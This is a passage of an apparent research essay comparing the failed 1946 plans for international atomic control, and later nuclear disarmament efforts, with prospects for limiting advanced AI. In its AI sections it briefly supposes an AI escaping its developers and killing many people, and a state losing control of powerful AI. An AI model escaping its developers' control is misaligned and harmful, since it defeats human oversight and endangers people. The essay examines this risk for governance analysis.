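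Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues unanimously opposed this addition, apparently because they thought it unworkable. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the dispute over the veto probably mattered little strategically, since the only real sanction was the threat of war. A veto in the Security Council could not have stopped the United States from attacking a country that was building bombs. Baruch's own delegation came close to making this point in a July memorandum, where it noted that the UN Charter already recognized a right of self-defense against armed attack and suggested that the treaty could define "armed attack" to include some preparations for an atomic one.

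Baruch's plan would also have removed the American veto in atomic matters. The United States had strongly supported the veto when countries negotiated the UN Charter in 1945, because the government would not let other countries order American forces into action. But giving up this veto was not much of a sacrifice in 1946, because the United States could usually count on a majority at the UN and the Soviet Union could not.

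Baruch also reduced the Authority's role in mining. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on his team, doubted that the Authority could manage every source of uranium. John Hancock, one of the bankers, argued that countries would never let it own mines where uranium was a by-product of a more important metal. A mining executive warned Baruch that international management would upset wages. Baruch therefore proposed that the Authority have "dominion" over raw materials, a vaguer word than ownership, with the arrangement depending on the deposit. The Authority would own the uranium and thorium once they were mined, but countries and companies could keep running the mines.

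Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a shift from the Authority to private industry. That's true of mining, but Baruch changed the rest of the system much less. In his speech, he still gave the Authority full managerial control over the production of dangerous material, ownership of the product, and the sole right to do research on atomic explosives.

Zaidi and Dafoe also criticize the plan for starting with a survey of Soviet uranium, which would have revealed secret information before the United States gave up anything comparable. They call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then quit. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the consultants, who had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first task and thought nothing else could work without it.

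Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the Authority full information on how to produce atomic energy. It would do this only after countries had agreed on an adequate system of control, including punishments, and put it into effective operation. He didn't give a date or say who would decide that the system was adequate. He said a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before giving up a winning weapon, and the same could be said of a country that had to give up its chance of getting one.

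### The Soviet counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on June 19 with a plan that reversed the order of the American one. Countries would first sign an agreement not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper account published two days later, adds that countries would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violators. Gromyko also proposed two committees, one to organize the exchange of scientific information and the other to recommend ways to make sure countries kept the agreement. He rejected any weakening of the veto.

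Only the United States had bombs to destroy, about nine at the time. It would have lost them all within three months, before any inspectors were at work, whereas the Soviet Union would have given up only its right to build some. The United States could not accept this, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians don't think the Soviet Union expected it to. Wu quotes one historian who thought the proposal was not really a plan, because Gromyko was deliberately vague about how control would work.

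At the end of July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Security Council, as well as violators' own national courts, would act against them, with sanctions from the Council if necessary. But because the veto remained, the Soviet Union or the United States could have blocked any sanctions against itself. Gromyko also complained that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, which he considered incompatible with national sovereignty.

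The Soviet Union took a softer position on inspection that autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces the change through Stalin's papers. On October 12 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that seeming to oppose any verification weakened its position. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On November 9 he approved a proposal by Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Holloway cautions that this doesn't mean Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement possible or desirable. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and it continued throughout the talks.

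The table compares the seven plans.

| Plan | What the United States gives up, and when | What other countries give up | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr, July 1944 | Secrecy about its bomb project, before the war ends | Secrecy about their own research | Not specified |
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | Scientific secrets, but not manufacturing or military ones | Secrecy about their science; they admit inspectors | An international inspection body |
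| Bush, November 1945 | Scientific secrets first, practical knowledge next, bombs last | Military use of atomic energy; secrecy about materials and plants | UN inspectors |
| Cohen and Pasvolsky, December 1945 | As in Bush's plan, but the stages may overlap | As in Bush's plan | UN inspectors |
| Acheson and Lilienthal, March 1946 | Some theory at once; plants and bombs over several years, on a schedule open to negotiation | Control of uranium and thorium early on; the right to run dangerous plants | The Authority gives warning and other countries respond |
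| Baruch, June 1946 | Plants in stages; bombs once controls and penalties are working | Information about uranium and thorium early on; the right to run dangerous plants | The Security Council, with no veto |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | All its bombs, within three months | The right to build bombs, from the start | National courts and the Security Council, with the veto |

In every American plan that dealt with the bombs, the United States would give them up at or near the end, whereas Gromyko wanted it to give them up first.

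### The vote of December 1946

In July Gromyko told the Commission that his government could not accept the American proposals as a whole or in part. The Commission then turned to a committee of scientists, who reported in October that they saw no scientific reason to think effective control was technologically impossible. The Soviet member called their conclusions hypothetical because they rested on limited information. Most of that information had come from the United States.

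Baruch put forward his proposals for the Commission's final report on December 5, and the Commission included them. According to a press account from the time, in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the report called for one treaty that would cover everything, including a ban on atomic weapons. An international agency would manage the most important plants itself, and no country could use a veto to protect a willful violator. The Commission did not insist that the agency own the mines.

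The Commission approved the report at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but Holloway and Wu both make clear that it took place in the Atomic Energy Commission. Security Council records show that the Council received the report afterwards, with a letter dated December 31.

The Soviet Union could not block reports in the Commission, which approved its second in September 1947 despite a Soviet vote against it. But only the Security Council could act on the reports, and the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Council failed to agree on the first report and sent the question back to the Commission in March 1947. In the summer of 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution that would have approved all of the Commission's work. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that autumn by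 40 votes to 6, with four abstentions, but its resolution was not binding.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept working on bombs while they negotiated. In 1945 Bush and Conant had estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build one, and Groves had guessed twenty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and sooner than the five to twenty years that Lilienthal's consultants had estimated. The General Assembly suspended the Commission's talks that November. By then, the United States had transferred no plants or bombs to international control.

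## Why the atomic plans failed and what that shows about AI

International control of atomic energy required both the United States and the Soviet Union to agree, but it is doubtful that either wanted an agreement in 1946 on terms the other could have accepted. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. If they are right, more skillful diplomacy would not have saved the plans, and no one can single out the American attachment to the bomb as the cause of their failure.

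### American reluctance

After the war the United States no longer had enough troops to defend Western Europe, and its officials counted on the bomb to make up the difference. General Groves told Congress in January 1946 that the only choices were an enforceable world agreement against atomic weapons or exclusive supremacy for the United States and its dependable allies. He thought the country could safely give up the bomb only after the world had outlawed war, and he didn't expect that to happen.

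The Joint Chiefs of Staff took a similar view in a secret memorandum that month. "The United States should not destroy its bombs," they wrote. They knew of no realistic inspection system that would stop a capable country from making its own, and pointed out that even one that was 99 percent effective would guarantee nothing. They also opposed, for the time being, exchanging information about raw materials. They thought it worth exploring a plan in which other countries would make the United States the trustee of all atomic bombs, which it could use to destroy any unauthorized bomb factory, but they doubted that the Soviet Union would agree.

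Yet the same memorandum urged the United States to lead the effort for international control. The chiefs thought American industry was an unusually good target for atomic weapons because it was concentrated in a few places. They also expected the American lead to shrink, so they wanted action before other countries had bombs. They understood the case for bargaining early, but they didn't want to give up the weapons they would have been bargaining over.

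Many officials saw less need to hurry because they expected the monopoly to last. Groves's confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that an Allied trust controlled 97 percent of the world's output. Because of the secrecy, most of his colleagues couldn't examine his reasoning. Many also looked down on Soviet industry. A joke in wartime Washington was that the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. But the Soviet Union's yearly economic output was roughly 14 times what the American bomb project had cost, as Carl Shulman pointed out to Zaidi and Dafoe.

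Secrecy misled American officials about their own strength too. A January 1946 war plan assumed 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven. Truman did not learn the true number until Lilienthal told him in 1947, and it visibly shocked him. In 1946 he may well have thought his bargaining position was much stronger than it was.

Baruch's team was reluctant to make large concessions. Most historians conclude that the team thought its plan was already the most the United States could safely offer, and that it preferred no agreement to a less favorable one because it expected the country to stay dominant for decades without a deal. The historian Shane Maddock goes further and treats the plan as deliberate propaganda. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, when he decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy.

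Other Americans were sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's drafters believed it could work. Oppenheimer, who wrote much of it, called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory. He criticized his government for relying on UN committees instead of approaching the Soviet leaders directly, and for preaching openness while guarding its secrets. In 1948 he wrote that Soviet refusal to cooperate was an essential part of the explanation for the failure, but not all of it.

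### Stalin's bomb

The Soviet cables in Holloway's Wilson Center article suggest that Stalin and Molotov treated the talks mainly as a contest for world opinion. On October 27, 1946, Molotov sent Stalin an outline of a General Assembly speech calling for a ban on atomic weapons. When he gave the speech two days later, he attacked the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly and warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". On November 7 he reported that the Americans were criticizing the Soviet proposals because they didn't mention international control. He suggested permanent inspection bodies in response to this criticism, so the suggestion is weak evidence that Stalin had changed his mind about inspectors.

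The Soviet Union could compromise when little was at stake. In early December Molotov accepted an American draft on general arms reductions as a starting point, and on December 14 a committee of the General Assembly unanimously adopted a version with most of his changes. But that resolution was not binding, and two weeks later the Soviet Union abstained on the atomic report, which proposed a binding treaty. In November 1948, draft instructions for Soviet diplomats called a proposed system of production quotas useless unless countries banned atomic weapons.

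Historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He does not seem to have feared an arms race, because he expected to catch up or to compensate with his large army. He also opposed letting in foreign inspectors. They might have revealed the locations of Soviet atomic plants to American bombers, and greater openness could have weakened his hold on power. Skobel'tsyn, the scientific adviser who wanted a more flexible position on inspections, thought any controlling body would probably be American in practice.

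Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't give up his. This is one diplomat's recollection, and Stalin gave his diplomats little freedom or influence. But it fits what Stalin did, since he ordered the crash program ten months before Baruch presented his plan and never slowed it down.

It is harder to know how Stalin would have responded to an earlier and more generous offer. Bohr wanted to approach the Soviet Union in 1944, before the bomb existed, but nobody tried. By August 1945, when Stalin ordered the crash program, he had seen the United States build atomic bombs in secret and drop two on Japan.

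### Stages, spies and quarrels

Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace made the best-known American criticism of the Baruch Plan in a letter to Truman in July 1946. He thought the Soviet Union had "only two cards" to bargain with: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had advanced or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had atomic bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases covering half the globe. Wallace objected that Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to reveal both secrets at once, before the Americans decided whether to continue.

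The letter reached the newspapers in September, and Truman demanded Wallace's resignation two days later. The notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, a document from Roosevelt's papers, describe the public quarrel that followed. Baruch called Wallace's account either misinformation or a complete distortion, and Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexibility had created the deadlock.

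Wallace was largely right. Negotiations might also have exposed an American secret, Groves's uranium purchases, but the Americans would still have had their bombs and plants if the talks had collapsed after the first stage. Gromyko's plan favored the Soviets just as heavily. Any sequence of steps would have favored one side, because one country had bombs and the other had mainly its secrets.

A fairer sequence was possible, though. *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the Americans should go on making bombs through most of the process. The United States could have offered to stop making them when the uranium survey began. A year's pause would have meant about four fewer bombs. Stalin would probably still have refused, but the offer would have been a much better test of his intentions.

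Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had already made some American secrets less useful for bargaining. The American government had revealed more in the Smyth Report, an official account of the project published in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. The exposure of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 turned many Americans against international control. Historians disagree about how much the spying affected American policy. Katherine Sibley argues that it destroyed trust, while Gregg Herken thinks it mattered less.

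The two governments were also quarreling over Poland, Romania and Germany, and then over Iran and Turkey. Truman's decision to cut off lend-lease, the wartime aid program, may have hardened Soviet attitudes. Each dispute gave both governments another reason to want the bomb and to doubt that the other would keep an agreement about it.

### What would have had to be different

Zaidi and Dafoe think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough. They list five ways in which history might have gone differently enough for international control to succeed:

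1. The Soviet Union accepts a junior position in the world. The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that this could have happened if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945.
2. The two countries have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
3. They are equal in both conventional and nuclear strength, so that each can give up the same things.
4. Their leaders look much further ahead, or fear an arms race much more.
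5. The United States stops the Soviet program by force or threats.

Only the first, second and fourth describe a leading state sharing control while it is still ahead. In the third there is no leader, and in the fifth the leader has won.

"Overdetermined" may be too strong a word, because the causes fed each other. Quarrels over Europe made the bomb more attractive, and the American bomb made Stalin more determined to have his own. If one cause had been weakened early enough, the others might have weakened too. Someone would have had to do this before the end of 1945, and it isn't obvious who could have. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko think Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been at the end of his, which casts doubt on the suggestion that Roosevelt would have managed it if he had lived.

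### How much one failure can prove

In 1946 the United States offered, on conditions, to give up its atomic monopoly, and the Soviet Union, the weaker country, turned the offer down. This fits poorly with the pessimistic argument about AI, in which 1946 is a case of a leading state clinging to its power.

The failure of the talks is weak evidence about whether leading states will share control of such a technology. Suppose someone is evenly divided between the view that they never will and the view that they sometimes will. The talks were certain to fail if the first view is right, but they might still have had a 90 percent chance of failing if the second is right, because Stalin also had to agree. Learning that they failed should therefore raise this person's confidence in the first view only from 50 to about 53 percent.

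The American offer is stronger evidence, since the United States did not have to make one. How strong depends on how likely a government that meant to keep the bomb was to make the same offer. Such a government had reasons to make it, because the public wanted talks and the Soviet Union could be blamed if they failed. The person in the example should lower their estimate from 53 to 27 percent if such a government was only a third as likely as a sincere one to make the offer, and should stay at 53 if it was equally likely.

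The terms make the second possibility hard to dismiss. The United States could have stopped halfway, after giving up some information but none of its bombs, so it risked fairly little by making the offer. Nobody found out whether Congress and the Joint Chiefs would have gone through with the last stage. The episode shows that a leading state can adopt joint control as its official policy, but not that it will carry the policy out.

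Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the whole period is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how people made decisions instead of relying on the outcome, and the lessons from that are somewhat firmer. Radical proposals became government policy within months of Hiroshima. Hard-headed officials supported them but dropped them quickly, and secrecy gave a few people such as Groves great influence over everyone else's estimates.

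### How AI differs from the bomb

Many researchers doubt that nuclear history is a good guide to AI. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and defends the comparison, arguing that it gives people concepts for thinking about rivalry, shows them what won't work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These uses don't require the two technologies to be much alike, but predicting whether a leading state will share control does, so the differences matter more here.

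**Private developers.** Private companies develop most AI and will probably keep advancing the science whatever governments do. This makes joint control harder than it was in 1946, when the government owned the atomic project. It is a smaller obstacle to mutual limits because governments routinely regulate private companies, although the companies would worry about foreign inspectors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff raised a similar concern in 1946, objecting that inspectors would threaten patents and commercial secrets.

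**Economic value.** In 1946 nobody knew whether atomic energy would ever be profitable, and only a few places had atomic plants, so Baruch was offering to hand over an industry that barely existed. AI is already a major industry, so a leader would give up far more, and inspectors would have to separate dangerous work from a huge amount of ordinary business. But a leader could also offer more in return, such as cheap access to its AI, which might persuade a follower to accept limits that kept it in second place. AI's economic value probably makes joint control less likely, but its effect on mutual limits is less clear.

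AI may lack the plateau that Zaidi and Dafoe see in the strategic value of nuclear weapons. *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), by Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, suggests why this matters. Hatz reports that they contrast the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

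The contrast is useful, but the two agreements differed in more than timing. Baruch's plan would eventually have taken away American bombs, whereas the treaty let the superpowers keep theirs, so they had to give up much less. The plan's apparent unfairness was also probably not the Soviet Union's only reason for refusing it in 1946. If Gromyko was right about Stalin, a fairer plan would have failed too. A proposal for AI will probably fail if it locks in one country's lead, but fairness alone may not be enough for it to succeed.

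If AI never reaches a plateau, a moment like the one that made the 1968 treaty possible may never arrive. But the United States and China can already destroy each other's cities with nuclear weapons. Unless AI changes that, an American president who agreed to limit AI would not leave the country undefended, which is what the generals feared in 1946.

The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to give up in 1946, but China has advanced AI, which Wildeford and Delaney put about six months behind America's in 2025. Both countries could therefore open data centers to inspectors on the same day, which would avoid much of the dispute over which side must act first. They are also closer to the equal strength on Zaidi and Dafoe's list. This makes mutual limits more realistic than they were in 1946, at least while the gap stays small.

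AI model weights can be copied, so a leading state could hand them over and still keep a copy. Other countries would therefore find it much harder to verify that it had given up its weights than that it had given up uranium. Releasing the weights could also spread a dangerous model worldwide in a way that has no parallel with bombs.

Chips are a better match for uranium. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Summerscales quotes, explains that the 1946 plans focused on uranium because nobody could make a bomb without it, however much they knew. Running a stolen model likewise takes chips. Chips would be harder for inspectors to detect because they aren't radioactive, but they may be easier to control because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, whereas uranium turned out to be more plentiful than people thought. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*,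 concludes that rules like those for nuclear technology may suit AI that is seriously dangerous, expensive to acquire and use, and dependent on physical equipment that someone can monitor. The comparison with uranium would no longer help much if better algorithms made powerful AI cheap to run.

By 1946 everyone had seen what an atomic bomb could do to a city. AI has produced no such demonstration, so politicians may find its danger harder to take seriously. But the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, says it is too simple to suppose that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Hiroshima led governments to consider international control, but it also led Stalin to speed up his own program. An AI disaster could have either effect. If an AI escaped its developers and killed many people, governments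 might want limits, but if one country used AI to win a war in a week, its rivals would probably speed up their own AI development.

A state that builds very powerful AI might lose control of it even if no rival ever catches up. Truman did not face this risk with atomic bombs. He had to worry about a future arms race, but the danger would come mainly from other countries' weapons, so keeping his own seemed safe. The risk of losing control gives a leader a reason to accept limits that Truman lacked, and this may be the most hopeful difference between AI and the bomb. It is a stronger argument for limits than for joint control, because an AI could also escape from an international project.

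Leaders also have to believe in the risk. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that people can easily see why a bomb is dangerous, whereas the case that AI might escape relies more on theory and can sound fantastic. A president who dismisses it will have much the same reasons as Truman had to hold on to the lead.

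## Later plans to pool or abolish nuclear weapons, and states that gave them up

Governments considered giving up or sharing nuclear weapons several more times after 1946. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed abolition in 1961 and 1986, and between those talks the United States offered its allies part of a nuclear fleet. These plans failed, but the superpowers accepted limits on their arsenals, and four smaller states gave up every nuclear weapon on their territory.

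### General disarmament, 1961

In September 1961, a month after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on principles for disarming almost completely. John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet diplomat, had negotiated them over the summer. The *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961), submitted to the UN, called for states to destroy their nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them, and to keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order. States would also provide soldiers for a UN peace force. Inspectors from a new disarmament organization would be free to go wherever they needed to, and no state could veto a visit.

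The two sides reached this agreement by leaving out a sentence the Americans wanted, which would have had inspectors check the weapons a country kept as well as those it destroyed. If a country declared 1,000 missiles and promised to destroy 500, the Soviets would let inspectors watch it destroy the 500 but not search for others hidden elsewhere. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* (1961), Zorin argued that any control beyond the disarmament measures themselves would become a way to collect intelligence. He had a point, since inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also show a rival where to strike, as Coe and Vaynman argue.

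They also disagreed about who would command the peace force. Zorin wanted a "troika" of Western, Communist and neutral states to run it, and McCloy objected that this would bring back the veto.

In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and Dean advised Kennedy to drop the disputed sentence because refusing would look like an excuse to avoid agreement. Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought the United States could accept the result, since it was "not a disarmament agreement or plan". The principles are therefore poor evidence that either government was ready to disarm.

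The last stage of the American program that followed on September 25 would still have left no state strong enough to challenge the UN peace force, making the UN something close to Bostrom's singleton. The Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty to the United Nations disarmament committee in Geneva in March 1962, and the United States submitted an outline in April. The Soviet draft eliminated all missiles and bombers in the first stage, while the Americans proposed to cut major weapons by 30 percent over three years. As in 1946, the two governments could not agree on how quickly the side with more nuclear weapons should give them up, and they soon turned to narrower subjects such as nuclear testing.

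### A shared fleet with an American veto

The Multilateral Force (MLF) was probably the closest a leading state has come since 1946 to pooling nuclear weapons. *An Analysis of the MLF* describes a planned fleet of 25 ships resembling merchant vessels, each carrying eight Polaris missiles and a crew from several NATO countries. The Wilson Center's *Present at the Undoing* explains that the Soviet Union's new long-range missiles had made Europeans doubt that the United States would risk its own cities to defend theirs. Washington hoped that a share in the fleet would reassure them and keep West Germany from building a bomb.

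The allies would not have gained control of the weapons. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964), President Johnson insisted that the force could fire only with American consent. He would reconsider if Europe united under a government able to decide on nuclear war, but every member would still have to approve the change. The allies might have been able to block a launch but could not have ordered one, and the United States would have kept thousands of other warheads under its sole control.

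Few allies thought this was worth the cost. The Dutch defense minister called the fleet "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable". France opposed it, and a new British government proposed a different force. In his memorandum, Johnson told American officials not to press for a binding agreement, and he leaked it to the *New York Times* to make sure that the plan's supporters on his staff obeyed. According to an official US State Department history, in December 1966 NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group where allies could discuss how the weapons might be used. This gave them a right to be consulted, but not the share of control they had asked for.

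The first advantage Johnson listed for the MLF was that it would lead Britain to give up its own strategic weapons, and the second was that it would make a separate German "nuclear adventure" less likely. He was offering allies a share in the force to reduce the number of countries with their own nuclear weapons.

### Reykjavik, 1986

In January 1986 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by the year 2000. Many American officials considered this propaganda, but President Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive (2016). The two men met that October in Reykjavik, Iceland.

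The US State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986) records how close Reagan and Gorbachev came to a deal to abolish nuclear weapons. Both sides proposed halving their long-range nuclear weapons by the end of 1991. The Americans wanted to eliminate all ballistic missiles by the end of 1996, and Gorbachev wanted to eliminate bombers too. Reagan then said he would be fine with eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev agreed, and Secretary of State George Shultz said, "Let's do it."

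The talks broke down over the word "laboratory". Reagan was sponsoring the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to develop missile defenses, some of them in space. Gorbachev insisted that this research be confined to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused. He had promised Americans he would not give up SDI, and he thought of it as insurance in case a madman someday built nuclear weapons again. Gorbachev said he would be called a fool in Moscow if he cut his missiles while the Americans developed a way to stop them.

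Deep cuts would have made a missile defense much more valuable. Suppose only the United States has a defense, and it can stop nine warheads in ten. Against 10,000 Soviet warheads it is nearly useless, because 1,000 get through. But if both countries have disarmed and each secretly rebuilds 50 warheads, only five Soviet warheads get through, while all 50 American ones arrive. Any agreement that leaves countries with very little advanced AI will have the same problem, because a small secret advantage matters more when nobody else has much.

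Reagan offered to share SDI, but Gorbachev did not believe him and replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006, *The Reykjavik File*). Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the American negotiators that their terms required "an exceptional level of trust". This was a commitment problem, since neither leader could guarantee what his successors would do with a working missile defense in 1996.

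Even a signed agreement might not have lasted. By October 30 Gorbachev was prepared to allow tests in the air and on the ground, though not in space, but the White House was already backing away. A directive Reagan signed on November 3 left out his remarks about abolishing all nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs warned that giving up ballistic missiles alone would require much more spending on conventional forces.

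The Reykjavik summit is the best evidence that the leaders of two nuclear superpowers can sincerely want to abolish nuclear weapons. It is also evidence that a state may agree to give up the weapons it has but refuse to give up research that could put it ahead later. With AI, research is most of what a leading state would want to keep.

### Inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began as a modest version of joint control. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that governments give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for peaceful uses. The IAEA opened in 1957, but the superpowers never gave it much uranium. It became mainly an inspectorate that also helps countries use nuclear technology. Lilienthal's consultants had thought roughly this kind of body too weak in 1946.

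The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) most important work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty recognizes five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Under Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament, but the article sets no deadline or penalty.

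The United States wanted the treaty for its own security. The US State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* shows that Johnson's advisers unanimously thought stopping the spread of nuclear weapons served the national interest. The treaty also makes joint control harder, because Article I forbids the nuclear powers to transfer their weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". The Soviet Union wanted this rule to prevent anything like the MLF, but on its face it would also stop a nuclear power from handing its bombs to the UN.

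The treaty has worked well as a way to limit the number of nuclear powers. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan also helped, by giving them less reason to build bombs.

Article VI has worked much less well. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986. By January 2025 it had 12,241, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figure cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The United States and Russia made most of these cuts in agreements with each other or on their own initiative, and they still hold about 90 percent of all warheads.

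The members' review conference failed in May 2026 for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran must never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and complained that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference's president called the outcome "disastrous". Negotiators had already dropped a call for the United States and Russia to start talks on limiting their arsenals.

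Iran is also the IAEA's hardest current test. Inspectors have had no access to its key nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025. A second war began in February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. Before the first attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

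Iran says it won't discuss the inspectors' return while the United States threatens new strikes. It has also asked the IAEA to keep its work confidential, because Washington is offering up to $20 million for information about the program, according to The Insider's *Иран отказался обсуждать с МАГАТЭ возвращение инспекторов, пока США угрожают новыми ударами*. A country that fears attack has a real reason not to want inspectors to locate its uranium, though it may also have something to hide.

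### Cuts that both superpowers accepted

The superpowers had more success when each limited its own arsenal and kept control of what remained. In December 1987, fourteen months after Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each country also stationed inspectors at the gates of a missile plant in the other. Stalin and Khrushchev would hardly have considered this, so a government that refuses inspectors may later accept them.

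Larger treaties then limited long-range weapons. The last of them, New START, took effect in 2011. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), it limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

None of these limits is still in force. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. The Covid pandemic halted inspections under New START in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine prevented them from resuming. New START expired in February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia says the United States never answered its offer to keep the warhead limits for another year, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo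 về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, but China thinks it is too early to join because its arsenal, at about 600 warheads, is much smaller. A ceiling near 1,550 would let China build many more, and a freeze at present levels would leave it permanently behind, so it is hard to find a limit that both countries would consider fair.

The INF Treaty lasted about three decades and New START fifteen years. That is a good record for limits between rivals, but a state that permanently gave up AI in exchange for limits on its rival would need those limits to last longer.

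### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Its white minority government secretly made six bombs between the late 1970s and 1989, using uranium from its own enrichment plant. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in September 1989, soon ordered the program closed. Technicians had taken the bombs apart by 1991, when the country joined the NPT. De Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

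President F. W. de Klerk said that South Africa's nuclear bombs no longer had a purpose. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Cold War was ending, while the program hindered better relations with other countries. Some critics suspect that his government also did not want to leave the bombs to a Black majority government led by the African National Congress. No foreign power gave South Africa a security guarantee in return.

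IAEA inspectors could check South Africa's account because uranium is hard to create or destroy. They studied the enrichment plant's operating records, worked out how much bomb material it should have made, and compared that amount with what South Africa handed over for inspection. This method could not confirm that a state had deleted its model weights, because weights can be copied.

South Africa's disarmament shows that a government can give up nuclear weapons it fully controls. But South Africa had six bombs and no nuclear rival in its region, so it was not giving up a lead over anyone who could threaten it.

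### Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, long-range nuclear weapons remained in three new countries besides Russia. Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory.

| State | Weapons | Who could launch them | Last weapon gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 6 bombs | Its own government | 1991 |
| Kazakhstan | About 1,400 long-range warheads | Moscow | April 1995 |
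| Ukraine | About 1,900 long-range warheads | Moscow | June 1996 |
| Belarus | 81 long-range warheads | Moscow | November 1996 |

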